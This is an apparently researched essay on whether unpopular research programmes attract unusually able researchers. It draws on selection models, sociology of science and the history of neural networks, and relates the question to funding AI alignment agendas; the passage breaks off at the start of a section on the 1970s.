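# Do unpopular research programmes attract unusually able researchers, and what would that mean for funding AI alignment?

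## What the claim says and how it could be tested

In any field, a few lines of research attract most of the people, money and esteem, while others have only a small number of supporters, whom most colleagues think mistaken. Occasionally, one of these unpopular lines becomes widely accepted, and its early supporters turn out to include some of the field's most distinguished researchers. This has led to a common belief that unpopular research attracts unusually able researchers, and to some advice that funders should look for talent where few others are looking.

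The best-known recent case is artificial neural networks, the basis of today's AI. These are computer programs, loosely modelled on the brain, that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many simple units. When Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, the approach was "in disrepute", according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, because many computer scientists had taken a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert to show that it was nonsense. Two management scholars, Rappa and Debackere (1991), estimated in *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* that the field had perhaps a few hundred researchers worldwide in the early 1970s, more than the few dozen in the usual account. That account fits the mid-2000s better, after a boom and a second fall from favour. In Scientific American's *Springtime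 for AI*, Yoshua Bengio recalled a Canadian programme under Hinton that included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Bruno Olshausen, Bengio himself and several others, at a time when it was hard to publish such work or persuade graduate students to take it up. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the announcement in DFKI's *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2019) placed them "among a small group who remained committed" to the approach. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

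Perhaps so small a group held so many future laureates because able people had gone there on purpose. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought along these lines in a 1983 paper, "Unfashionable Pursuits". The New York Times' *Lunch With Freeman Dyson, in 196,883 Dimensions* quotes his advice to seek out "the rare individualists who do not fit into the prevailing pattern". Bengio's more cautious lesson from neural networks was that science needs a diverse portfolio, including ideas temporarily out of favour. This lesson does not depend on any claim about who works on such ideas.

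According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the philosopher Imre Lakatos used "research programme" to mean a series of theories that share a hard core of central theses. Around this core is a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which researchers revise when predictions fail. A programme is progressive while its successive theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating when they stop doing so. For neural networks, the core was roughly the conviction that intelligence can come from training networks of simple units. Researchers could change the network's design or the training method many times without giving up that conviction.

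### Three versions of the claim

"Unusually able" could mean that the average member of an unpopular programme is abler than the average researcher in the field. It could also mean that a larger share of the programme's members are highly able, say in the top 1% of researchers, or that the programme has more such people than its popular rivals do. Talent concentration, the share of a programme's members who are highly able compared with the same share in the whole field, measures the second of these.

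One version of the claim can be true of a programme while another is false. Suppose that ability is a single number and follows a bell curve across the field, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top 1 percent then scores above 2.33. Suppose also that ability in the unpopular programme follows a bell curve with a slightly lower mean, −0.2, and a larger standard deviation, 1.3, as might happen if it drew both cranks and visionaries. About 2.6 percent of its members would then score above 2.33, so exceptional people would be more than twice as common there as in the whole field, even though its average member would be less able.

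Headcount matters just as much. In a field of 5,000 researchers, 50 are in the top 1 percent. If an unpopular programme has 100 members and 4 of them are in that group, its share of top researchers is four times the field's, but the other 46 work elsewhere.

Some theory suggests that high average ability and small numbers go together. Gola (2022), in *On the Importance of Social Status for Occupational Sorting*, modelled why academia attracts skilled people although its wages are flat. In the model, if people care only about their standing within their occupation, academia can draw mainly the highly skilled, but it stays small. It can be both large and highly skilled if people also care about the standing of the occupation as a whole. Applying this model of occupations to research programmes is speculative. But an unpopular programme has little standing as a whole, so it would probably find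 it easier to achieve high average ability than to attract a large number of able people.

Which version of the claim matters depends on what a funder wants. A funder hoping for a single breakthrough should care most about the few most able researchers, while one who needs a hundred competent engineers should care about how many competent people the field attracts. The belief comes mostly from lists of prize-winners, which are at best evidence about the few most able.

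### What makes a programme unpopular

An unpopular research programme may have few researchers, little prestige or little funding, and it can lack one of these without lacking the others. After the AI boom of the 1980s, grants for AI research became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. But a history in Communications of the ACM finds no evidence that established AI faculty left in large numbers for other parts of computer science.

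Well-funded work can still lack prestige. Perl (1986), in *Popular and Unpopular Ideas in Particle Physics*, complained that the field put too much emphasis on fashionable ideas and gave too little reward for improving accelerators and detectors. Accelerators were among the most expensive instruments in science, but on Perl's account the people who improved them got too little credit. Low prestige and low pay presumably put off different people, so a funder may learn little from a finding about low-prestige work when deciding whether to support work that lacks only money.

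Calling a programme "neglected" adds the judgement that it receives less money or effort than its expected value would justify, which cannot be settled by counting researchers. Perpetual motion has very few researchers and is not neglected, while a popular programme may be neglected if its problem is important enough to justify even more effort. *The genius of the amateur*, an essay in Works in Progress, argues that the theory that a protein called amyloid beta causes Alzheimer's disease had a near-monopoly on research funding, which sidelined promising alternatives such as inflammation. Grant records could establish the near-monopoly, but the claim that the alternatives deserved more depends on their prospects and needs a separate defence.

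### Measuring ability

Any test of the claim needs a measure of ability, preferably one that dates from before the researcher joined the programme. The rank of the university where someone trained meets that condition, but a famous university helps a career as well as certifying talent. *Does your PhD's pedigree decide your career more than your papers do?* (2026) summarises a study of academic hiring in which only 5 to 23 percent of faculty, depending on the field, ended up at a more prestigious university than the one that gave them their doctorate. If employers rely this heavily on pedigree, later success among graduates of top departments is weak evidence that they were abler to begin with.

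Colleagues' ratings seem to be a more direct measure of ability, but they also reflect many other things. Airoldi and Moser (2024), in *Inequality in Science*, linked scientists in a 1921 biographical dictionary to their childhood homes in the US census and to their publications. Family background affected how much recognition people got from their peers, even after they had become scientists. A programme's popularity also distorts ratings of its members. While the programme is out of favour, most raters think its members are wasting their time, and after it wins acceptance, many of the raters are converts.

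Citation counts have a similar timing problem. Rappa and Debackere estimate that neural-network research grew from a few hundred people to several thousand during the 1980s, and each newcomer could cite the old papers. An early member's citation count would therefore have risen even without further work. Counting citations soon after publication reduces this problem but introduces a bias against unusual work, which can take longer to find readers. Works in Progress reports that citations to interdisciplinary papers peak on average seven years after publication, compared with three for specialised papers.

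Prizes are the worst measure for this purpose, although people cite them most. The Turing Award citation, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), honours breakthroughs that "have made deep neural networks a critical component of computing". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the physics prize for discoveries that "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (*Press release*, 2024). Both committees were partly rewarding the programme's success. If neural networks had never worked well, Hinton would have been just as able but would have won neither prize. So the prizes cannot show that the programme's members were exceptional when they joined it.

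Prizes also leave out people who are as good as the winners. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with contenders they considered similarly brilliant. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners published less, partly because they turned to unfamiliar topics. *Status spillovers* describes how a prize could also affect researchers who work on neighbouring subjects, either by bringing them new attention or by drawing attention away from them. Because a prize can change both how much researchers publish and how much attention they receive, recognition after a prize is a poor guide to ability before it.

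Better evidence comes from work that people did before the event. *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, an essay on the scientists whom Nazi Germany dismissed from its universities, gives a good example. The dismissed physicists made up 15 percent of the profession, but they had published 23.8 percent of its top-journal papers before 1933, and those papers drew 64 percent of the citations. Their share of papers was about 1.6 times their share of the profession, and their share of citations was more than four times as large as their share of the profession. A few very highly cited people could produce this gap between papers and citations, which is one more reason to consider the average and the top tail separately.

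But people who join a new programme rarely have such a record. Nearly 70 percent of the academics whom Rappa and Debackere classed as neural-network pioneers were students when they entered the field, and those students were 24 on average. At that age, people have grades, a university and perhaps a supervisor's letter, but few publications to count.

### Selection, formation and survivorship

The members of a once-unpopular programme might look exceptional today for any of three reasons. Able people may have been more likely than others to join it (selection). The programme may have made its members able, through close work with its leaders or the need to build everything themselves (formation). Or unpopular programmes may be nothing special, and people remember the few that succeeded and forget the rest (survivorship).

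Biographies rarely show whether an unfashionable research programme attracted exceptional researchers or helped to produce them. LeCun, for example, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto before moving to Bell Labs in 1988, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. That year fits both explanations equally well.

Survivorship is the easiest of the three to overlook. The Slate Star Codex post *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015) refers to a "small but prestigious pantheon of correct contrarians", but nobody keeps a similar list of contrarians who were wrong. The essay *Disciplined iconoclasm* quotes Carl Sagan's reminder that people "also laughed at Bozo the Clown", so being ridiculed is not evidence of being right.

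*The genius of the amateur* is a serious argument that contains this error. It covers about 200 winners of five prizes in computing and neuroscience, and reports that of the 18 whose citations connect AI with brain science, 14 (78 percent) were at least partly interdisciplinary by training. Outsiders may well have an advantage, but a list of winners can't establish it without the same figure for everybody else who tried to connect the two fields, which the essay doesn't give. It does say that interdisciplinary scientists, defined differently, made up 55 percent of all researchers in the 1960s, and the share would presumably be higher in a subject that spans two disciplines.

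People also remember only some of the members of programmes that succeeded. *The Balto Togo theory of scientific development* is named after two sled dogs in the 1925 relay that carried diphtheria serum to Nome, Alaska. Balto ran the last leg and got the statue, though Togo had covered the most miles and the hardest ground. The essay raises the question of whether Alfred Wegener, whom most people credit with continental drift, is another Balto. If fame works like this, the famous members of a programme are unrepresentative even of that programme.

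A less obvious problem arises from studying only the programmes that succeeded. If talent were spread across unpopular programmes at random, and those that happened to get able people were more likely to succeed, anyone who studied the successful ones would find that their members had been exceptional from the start, even on a perfect measure taken before they joined. They would wrongly conclude that unpopularity attracts talent. To avoid this error, a study would also need to include the unpopular programmes that failed.

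| If the pattern is due to | Entrants to programmes that later won | Entrants to programmes that later failed | After joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Abler than their contemporaries | Also abler | No special gain |
| Formation | No abler | No abler | They pull ahead the longer they stay |
| Survivorship | Perhaps abler, since able members help a programme win | No abler, perhaps less able | No special gain |

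To distinguish these explanations, a study could pick a date, list the programmes that were unpopular then, regardless of what became of them, and find everyone who was joining them. It would compare those people's earlier records with those of contemporaries from the same departments who chose popular topics, then follow both groups for years, including the people who quit. Those who quit are easy to miss. Rappa and Debackere drew their sample from people who published on neural networks in 1988 and 1989, which excludes anyone who tried the field in 1975 and gave up by 1980. All three explanations could also hold at once, in which case it would be more useful to estimate the size of each effect.

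What a funder should do depends on which explanation is right. If selection is strong, membership of an unpopular programme is some evidence of talent, and a funder who doubts the programme's theory may still have reason to back its researchers. If formation is strong, it makes sense to send promising students there. If survivorship explains everything, the distinguished histories of a few programmes are no reason to do either.

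### Why funders of AI alignment care

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, and on telling whether they do. Alignment researchers usually call a research programme an agenda, and an agenda can be very small. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in the online catalogue Shallow Review, estimates that the equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on the agenda it describes. They look for overlooked ideas and build prototypes, hoping to find methods that make a system both better aligned and more capable.

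There are many such agendas and no agreed method for choosing among them. Researchers also disagree about what counts as alignment research. A contributor to the online discussion *Defining alignment research* argues that trying to understand how neural networks work is not primarily alignment research, though many in the field expect it to help. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 essay, contends that the large majority of researchers work on easy problems instead of those on which humanity's survival may depend. Its author expected many readers to disagree. The usual credentials are less helpful here than in an older science, because researchers worried about existential risk from AI built much of their intellectual life outside academia, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

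Funders therefore have to bet on small groups whose theories they often cannot judge, and it would help them if an agenda's unpopularity were evidence about the people in it. They may also have little time to find out whether a theory is right, because many in the field expect AI systems capable enough to make a failure of alignment irreversible, and some expect them within a few years. By contrast, neural networks took forty years to get from Hinton's first graduate work to the commercial speech-recognition products of 2012.

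## Why able people might join or avoid an unpopular programme

Researchers who leave the mainstream of their field for an unpopular programme face a choice comparable to that of migrants. In *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* (1987), George Borjas showed that whether more able people migrate depends on how each country rewards ability, and that under some conditions the least able gain most by leaving. Economists had once believed that migrants were unusually able, and Borjas quoted a colleague's suggestion that people who move to the United States may be "more able and more highly motivated" than people born there. In a later paper, he concluded that no general law makes migrants more able than average.

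### A model of who joins

Suppose a researcher joins an unpopular programme if what she would gain (more interesting work and the credit she expects from it) exceeds what she would lose in jobs, grants and reputation. If neither the gain nor the loss depends on ability, able people join at the same rate as everyone else, however large the loss. Able people are more likely than others to join if the gain rises faster with ability than the loss does (positive selection), and less likely if the loss rises faster (negative selection).

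Borjas built on a model that the economist A. D. Roy published in 1951. As the teaching notes *Roy Model Simple Case* explain, each worker in the model has a separate skill for each of two occupations and chooses the one that pays more. The kind of people who switch occupations depends on two numbers. The first is *k*, the spread of rewards in the new occupation divided by the spread in the old one, so rewards vary more in the new occupation when *k* is above 1. The second is *ρ*, the correlation between what people would earn in the two occupations, which is close to 1 if both reward the same talents.

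In research, the mainstream takes the place of the old occupation and the unpopular programme takes the place of the new one, and rewards include reputation as well as pay. Joiners are above average by both standards if *k* is above 1 and *ρ* is greater than 1/*k*. They are below average by both standards if *k* is below 1 and *ρ* is greater than *k*. If *ρ* is smaller than both *k* and 1/*k*, they are below average by the mainstream's standards but above average by the programme's. Borjas called this last case refugee sorting, after people who leave a country following a Communist takeover and do well in a market economy.

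The illustrative figures below assume bell curves, as Borjas did, and a programme that 5 percent of the field joins. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the average joiner is from the field's average.

| Case | *k* | *ρ* | By the mainstream's standards | By the programme's standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive selection | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 above | 1.6 above |
| Negative selection | 0.67 | 0.8 | 1.6 below | 0.4 below |
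| Refugee sorting | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 below | 1.6 above |

An unpopular programme could just as easily have a *k* above 1 as below 1. It could be above 1 because, if the programme succeeds, its leaders get into the textbooks and its ordinary members get very little, whereas the mainstream offers ordinary researchers a tolerable career. But rewards in mainstream science are also very unequal. Nintil, a blog on how science works, reports that only about 1 percent of the scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011 published every year, and that this group accounted for 87 percent of all papers with more than 1,000 citations. *k* could be below 1 because someone who could have joined that group gives up a great deal by doing work that few colleagues read.

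Refugee sorting makes researchers' ability hard to measure. A study of people's grades and publications before they joined would find them worse than average, because those records mostly reflect the talents that the mainstream rewards. Yet they might be unusually good at what the new programme needs. The physicist Lee Smolin wrote in *Why No 'New Einstein'?* (2005) that many of Einstein's contemporaries did not think him unusually talented at mathematics, and that Einstein could not find an academic job at first. In Smolin's view, Einstein stood out for his creativity, intellectual independence and need to understand the logic of nature. A hiring committee would have had trouble seeing these qualities in a transcript.

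In Borjas's model, a higher cost of moving reduces the number of people who move and strengthens whatever selection was already there. Hardship therefore improves a programme's average only if able people were already more likely to join. Suppose that greater hardship cuts the joining rate in the table from 5 percent to 1 percent. With positive selection, the average joiner would go from 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations above the field by the mainstream's standards. With negative selection, the average joiner would go from 1.6 to 2.0 below.

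This result assumes that the cost is the same for everyone. Borjas noted that if costs vary, the conditions for positive and negative selection stay the same unless the correlation between costs and earnings is "excessive". That may be a reasonable assumption for migrants, who pay for tickets and visas, but it is much less safe for researchers, whose main sacrifice is the career they would otherwise have had.

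Able people may also be better at telling which unpopular ideas are promising. If so, they would join the good programmes and avoid the bad ones, and researchers in unpopular programmes might be no abler on average than researchers elsewhere. The unpopular programmes that later succeeded would still have had exceptional members from the start. A funder could then treat the arrival of able people as evidence in favour of a programme, but not its unpopularity as evidence that its members are able.

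### How small differences in joining rates add up

Fairly weak selection for ability can make a small programme look extraordinary. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 researchers in a field are highly able. If 4 percent of them and 1 percent of the others join an unpopular programme, it will have 4 highly able members and 9 others. About 31 percent of its members will be highly able, compared with 10 percent of the field, even though 96 of the 100 highly able researchers stayed in the mainstream.

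Selection could also run the other way in a field ten times as large. Of 10,000 researchers, 1,000 are highly able, and 0.5 percent of them join the programme, along with 1 percent of the others. The programme then has 95 members, of whom 5 (about 5 percent) are highly able. Able people tended to avoid this programme, but it still has one more of them than the 13-member programme. Someone who looked only at the most distinguished names would find the two equally impressive.

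The share of able people in the programme depends on the ratio of the two joining rates. Both fields have one able researcher for every nine others. If able people join at four times the rate of others, the programme will have four able members for every nine others. If they join at half the rate, it will have one for every eighteen. The size of the field doesn't change these proportions, but luck matters more in a smaller field. If everyone in the smaller field had the same 1 percent chance of joining, the programme would have one able member on average, but it would have four or more about 2 percent of the time. Among fifty such programmes, roughly one would have that many by luck alone, and historians might well write about that one.

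### What might attract able researchers

An unpopular programme has fewer people racing for the same discovery, and scientists get very little credit for coming second. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in an essay published in Portuguese as *O campo científico*, observed that someone who reaches a result a few weeks after a rival has worked for nothing. Hagstrom (1974), in *Competition in Science*, surveyed 1,718 American scientists and found that more than 60 percent had seen someone else publish their discovery first. About a third were worried about it happening to their current work. Competition also led scientists to change specialties.

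Scientists who published a lot and were often cited were more likely to lose such a race. This suggests that able people have a particular reason to look for quieter topics, but the finding has simpler explanations. Someone who writes thirty papers has more chances to be beaten to a result than someone who writes three. Productive people also tend to work on the problems that everyone wants to solve, and they win more races too. In any case, a scientist who wants to escape competition can move to a respectable neighbouring topic.

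Historical evidence suggests that able people do not generally avoid competition. Linköping University's *The origins of new disciplines in biology* describes a project that traced 22 research areas in the life sciences in Germany, Britain and the United States from 1750 into the twentieth century. Attention, resources and prestige went to the areas where competition was already most intense, because both scientists and officials took success in the academic job market as a sign of future value. The project tracked resources rather than ability, but if able people generally avoided competition, we would expect at least some of the attention to follow them.

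Security could also make able people more likely to join an unpopular programme. Someone with a permanent post, or a reputation strong enough to get another one, can spend years on an idea that fails and still have a career. Smolin praised France for giving permanent positions to a small number of very talented young scientists, which partly protects them from pressure to conform. He also pointed out that the few leading physicists who worked on the foundations of quantum mechanics had first made their names on other topics. If ability brings security, and security makes risks easier to take, able people should be over-represented among those who take risks.

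A good position can also keep people busy with other work. Bourdieu cites Lewis Feuer, a sociologist and philosopher, who suggested that France was an unlikely place for a revolution in physics because the state quickly gave the best graduates of its elite schools senior military and engineering posts. Einstein, by contrast, belonged to a circle of rebellious young intellectuals outside the official institutions. The important factor seems to be whether a job leaves its holder free to choose problems.

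Finally, able researchers may accept lower pay for interesting work. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, examined postdoctoral biologists who had each received several job offers. Among offers to the same person, the more scientific jobs paid less. The pattern depended on this within-person comparison, presumably because the strongest candidates get offers that are better in every way.

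In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) found that this taste is far from universal. They surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about the pay they would want in jobs that did or did not allow them to publish. Among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give up publishing without extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money to give it up. But they also wanted higher pay in jobs that allowed publishing, probably because they had better alternatives.

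Being able to publish is itself a conventional reward, and in the same survey people who cared about recognition from their peers put a higher price on it. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that able people care more about science and less about conventional rewards, and so would put up with unpopularity. Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* describes an earlier survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, in which abler people also wanted more money to give up publishing, because they cared more about it. Work in unpopular programmes is often hard to publish, as Bengio once found with neural networks. A scientist who accepts a lower salary in return for her colleagues' esteem may be especially unlikely to join a programme that those colleagues think is a mistake.

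In one version of a model by the economist Olszewski, the better researchers work on ideas they think are valuable to society, while weaker ones look for projects that will attract citations. If real scientists behaved this way, popular topics would draw the weaker researchers, and unpopular topics might keep more of the strong ones. What pioneers say about their own motives is only partial evidence that scientists do behave this way.

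### What might keep them away

Smolin's 2005 essay is mainly about what pushes researchers into large programmes. His example was string theory, which tries to describe all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings and had dominated its part of physics for about twenty years. People who join a programme of that size have many powerful senior scientists to recommend them for jobs. People who start their own programme have few or none. They must also develop their techniques alongside their ideas, so they publish fewer papers, and those papers get fewer citations than work on a topic hundreds of people are pursuing. Smolin wrote that young theorists who worked on alternatives to string theory had great difficulty finding any academic post in the United States.

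Smolin gave no figures for this, and he was not a neutral observer, since he worked at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, which exists to support independent thinkers. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that unpopular programmes attract more than their share of talent. Smolin answered that a few unusually creative people go their own way even though it harms their careers. *Nintil* quotes him as putting the number of such visionaries in quantum gravity and quantum theory at perhaps two dozen.

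Even if Smolin was right about the career risks, they deter able people more than others only if able people lose more by joining. That may depend on the job market. Suppose, for illustration, that jobs are scarce, and that leaving the mainstream cuts an able student's chance of a permanent post from 50 percent to 20 percent and an ordinary student's from 5 percent to 2 percent. The able student loses 30 percentage points and the ordinary one 3. If jobs are plentiful, the able student's chance might fall only from 95 to 90 percent, while the ordinary student's falls from 70 to 40. So the same unpopular programme might attract able people when universities are expanding and put them off at other times. A grant that guaranteed a salary for several years would also change how much each student stood to lose.

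Prestige might affect who joins a programme, apart from their chance of a job. Cole and Cole (1972), quoted by Nintil, argued that an occupation's power to attract very able recruits depends heavily on its prestige, working conditions and perceived opportunities. An unpopular programme does badly on at least prestige and perceived opportunities. A later study described by Nintil gives some reason to doubt that such factors greatly change the ability of recruits, at least across a whole discipline. American physics departments hired many new assistant professors in the mid-1960s and far fewer by 1975, but the proportion whose work was later cited hardly changed. If worse prospects had driven away either the best people or everyone else, that proportion should have changed.

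### Ability and standing

Sociologists who have studied intellectual revolts write mostly about the standing of the people involved, which is easier to observe than their ability. In *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* (1991), Bourdieu distinguished two ways for a newcomer to get ahead. A newcomer can follow a strategy of succession, solving recognised problems by accepted methods, and expect a predictable career. Or they can follow a strategy of subversion, attacking the principles on which the field judges its work. Subversion requires more of the newcomer and is riskier, and it succeeds only if the field changes its standards.

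Bourdieu thought that the choice depends on a person's scientific capital, the recognition and credentials they have built up. In *O campo científico*, he claimed that revolutions attract the newcomers with the most capital, even though they have the most to lose, because in an advanced science only they can master the problems and instruments that a revolution requires. He added that the founders of new fields have nearly always had plenty of capital but have been out of place in some way, for instance because of their class or ethnic background, or because they came from a more prestigious discipline.

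If this is right, a study that measured ability by university rank would find that rebels were abler than average. But part of the effect could come from the credential itself. Bourdieu argued that a rare degree encourages its holder to aim high and choose ambitious subjects. So if two students were equally able, the one from a famous department might still be more likely to join the unpopular programme than the one from an obscure department.

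Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, also emphasised high standing, but among established figures. They proposed that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the main tendencies in their field. This is weaker than the claim often attributed to them, that eminent people usually start such movements. They also proposed that movements succeed more often when they have funding, jobs and prestige, when members have places to meet potential recruits over a long period, and when members present their ideas in a way that appeals to the rest of the field.

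An eminent founder makes all of these conditions except the last easier to meet. So even if obscure people start most unpopular programmes, the ones that grow large enough for anyone to notice will tend to have distinguished leaders. This is another survivorship effect, and it operates before the theory succeeds or fails. It also concerns founders, who may be very different from the students they recruit.

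Frickel and Gross offered their propositions as a starting point, based on selected cases. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel said that case studies cannot show how movements in general arise, and that he was still looking for a way to identify movements systematically across disciplines and over long periods. Without a systematic list of movements, nobody can calculate what proportion had eminent founders, let alone able ones. Frickel also said that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. In his account, ideas win because their supporters build networks and alliances. If so, the members of a successful programme may have been exceptionally good organisers, which is probably not the ability most people have in mind when they praise scientific pioneers.

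### How a small group might make its members better

Researchers in an unpopular programme may also become more able after they join, which could be mistaken for selection. Everyone in the 13-member programme can know everyone else's work in detail, because it has only 78 possible pairs of colleagues, compared with 4,465 in the 95-member programme. A student in a small group may talk to its leader every week, hear about unpublished failed experiments, and get criticism from people who understand what she is trying to do. Because few tools exist, she may also have to build her own. Smolin believed that independent thinkers stay productive because they can invent new techniques when the ones they learned as students are no longer enough. He saw this ability as a trait they already had, but years of having to invent techniques could also produce it.

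The standard scientific example is the phage group, which formed around Max Delbrück in the 1940s to study viruses that infect bacteria. It helped to found molecular biology. The sociologist Nicholas Mullins traced its growth from a few scattered researchers into a close network and then a recognised specialty. Members agreed to concentrate on the same few viruses so they could compare results, and a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in New York trained newcomers. These arrangements could have improved almost anyone's work. But Delbrück was a theoretical physicist before he turned to biology, so he also fits Bourdieu's picture of a founder who arrives from a more prestigious discipline, already well equipped.

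Michael Farrell, another sociologist, found a similar closeness in what he called collaborative circles, such as the French Impressionists. Members often did their most original thinking in pairs, where they could try out an idea on a trusted friend before showing it to the group. John Parker and Edward Hackett (2012) studied a network of environmental scientists who held small meetings in remote places. They argued that the isolation and the strong feelings it produced built trust, which let members take intellectual risks and criticise one another. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel welcomed this attention to emotion as new to the theory he and Gross had proposed.

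These studies explain how formation could work, but they are weaker evidence of how much it matters. Farrell's circles are famous because their members did great work, and nobody knows how many equally close groups did poor work. None of the three studies randomly assigned similar people to small and large groups, which would be needed to separate the effect of the group from the qualities of those who chose it.

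Closeness can also do harm. Smolin warned that a group that has little contact with experiments or outsiders tends to read too much into its results, underestimate risks and put off hard questions. He was writing about large, dominant programmes, but a small programme that most of its field ignores may have even less contact with critics. Its members might learn a lot from one another and still share a mistake for years.

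## Neural networks from the perceptron to 2012

Neural networks fell out of favour twice, in the late 1960s and again in the late 1990s, and recovered both times. This makes them a better test than a field that was unpopular once and then succeeded, because researchers joined and left in both popular and unpopular periods. If unpopularity attracts able researchers, they should have joined during the unpopular periods, or at least stayed.

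### The perceptron and its limit

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, the most famous early neural network, in the late 1950s. Olazaran (1991) described the first machine, the Mark 1, in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drawing on interviews with many of the people involved. The Mark 1 filled a room at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Its 400 light sensors sent signals through largely random connections to 512 intermediate units, which sent signals on to eight output units. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, added up the results, and switched on if the total reached a threshold.

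The machine learned by adjusting its weights when it made a mistake. The weights of an output unit's active connections went up a little if the unit stayed off when it should have been on, and down if it came on when it should have stayed off. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights gives the right answers, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps.

For some tasks, no such setting exists. One is exclusive-or, in which an output unit with two inputs should switch on when exactly one of them is on. The unit's threshold has to be above zero, or it would switch on when both inputs are off. Each input must then be strong enough to reach the threshold alone, so the two together will always exceed it, switching the unit on when it should stay off. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then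 sends the output a signal of −2. If each input's weight to the output is 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, the total with both inputs on is 0, and the output stays off.

Rosenblatt's proof covered only one layer of adjustable weights, and nobody had a reliable way to train two. When a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of the earlier connections caused the error. Researchers knew about this well before the end of the 1960s. A 1961 review used exclusive-or as its example, and Rosenblatt listed fifteen unsolved problems in a 1962 book.

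Rosenblatt's best-known critic, Marvin Minsky, had been his classmate at the Bronx High School of Science and had built a neural-network machine in the 1950s. By the 1960s Minsky was a leader of symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by programming computers to manipulate symbols according to rules. He and Seymour Papert began a mathematical study of the perceptron in about 1963 and published it in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They proved, for example, that a perceptron with one adjustable layer can tell whether a picture has an odd or even number of black dots only if at least one intermediate unit receives input from the entire picture. They proved much less about networks with more adjustable layers, but their intuitive judgement of them was pessimistic.

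### Who left, and why

In the usual story, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* refuted neural networks and the field collapsed. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) calls this the official history and attributes it to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters gained control of money and positions and needed to justify abandoning neural networks. Papert was also uncomfortable with the story. He wrote in *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert) that it gave him "a role in a romantic story".

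The dates support Olazaran on one important point, because two of the three main neural-network projects in the United States had given up by about 1966, three years before the book came out. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group had worked on networks with more than one adjustable layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". They then turned to adaptive filters, which clean up signals using a learning rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had invented for neural networks. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen, Nils Nilsson and their colleagues met the same obstacle. They hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey.

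The technical criticism may still have mattered. Minsky had been arguing with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, so his objections could have influenced researchers long before he published them in full. The people who left also said they did so because they could not train the networks they needed. Olazaran belonged to a school of sociology that treats one side's technical superiority as a result of how a controversy ends, and so not as an explanation for the ending. But the interviews in his own thesis fit a more ordinary account, in which a real obstacle stopped progress and able people went elsewhere. His case is much stronger for what happened afterwards, when many researchers took theorems about one adjustable layer as a reason to abandon networks with several.

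Symbolic AI also had more money. Rosenblatt's main supporter was the US Office of Naval Research, which according to a former official there had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer. ARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, could spend hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions on a project. It supplied about 75 percent of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, and it had chosen to back symbolic AI. The Stanford Research Institute group did get ARPA money for Shakey, but Rosen recalled that this took about two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

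It is less clear how poorly funded Rosenblatt was. A colleague at Cornell remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which disappeared after Congress required military research to have a direct military use. Another former naval official, Yovits, doubted that more money would have helped, because the hardware for a much larger machine did not yet exist.

The people who left neural networks were able researchers. Hoff joined Intel and received much of the credit for inventing the microprocessor. Widrow won a major engineering prize in 1986 for contributions to telecommunications, where modems and echo cancellers used the learning rule. In 1968 Nilsson, his colleague Peter Hart and the newly hired Bertram Raphael published the A* algorithm, which is still a standard way for computers to find the shortest route. David Marr, who wrote influential papers on networks of neurons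 around 1970, moved to machine vision and a more symbolic approach. Minsky had left before any of them.

This looks more like negative selection than positive, because these people had good alternatives to a stalled subject. Leaving was also a good decision by most standards for Widrow and Hoff, because the solution they were looking for did not become widely known for another twenty years.

Rosenblatt stayed in the field. The head of his division at Cornell said that Rosenblatt chose the biggest problems he could see, even if they were unlikely to be solved within ten or twenty years, and ignored the effect on his reputation. His last perceptron project, Tobermory, was a machine meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a sailing accident on his forty-third birthday in 1971, leaving the field without its most committed leader just as it reached its lowest point.

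### Who carried on in the 1970s

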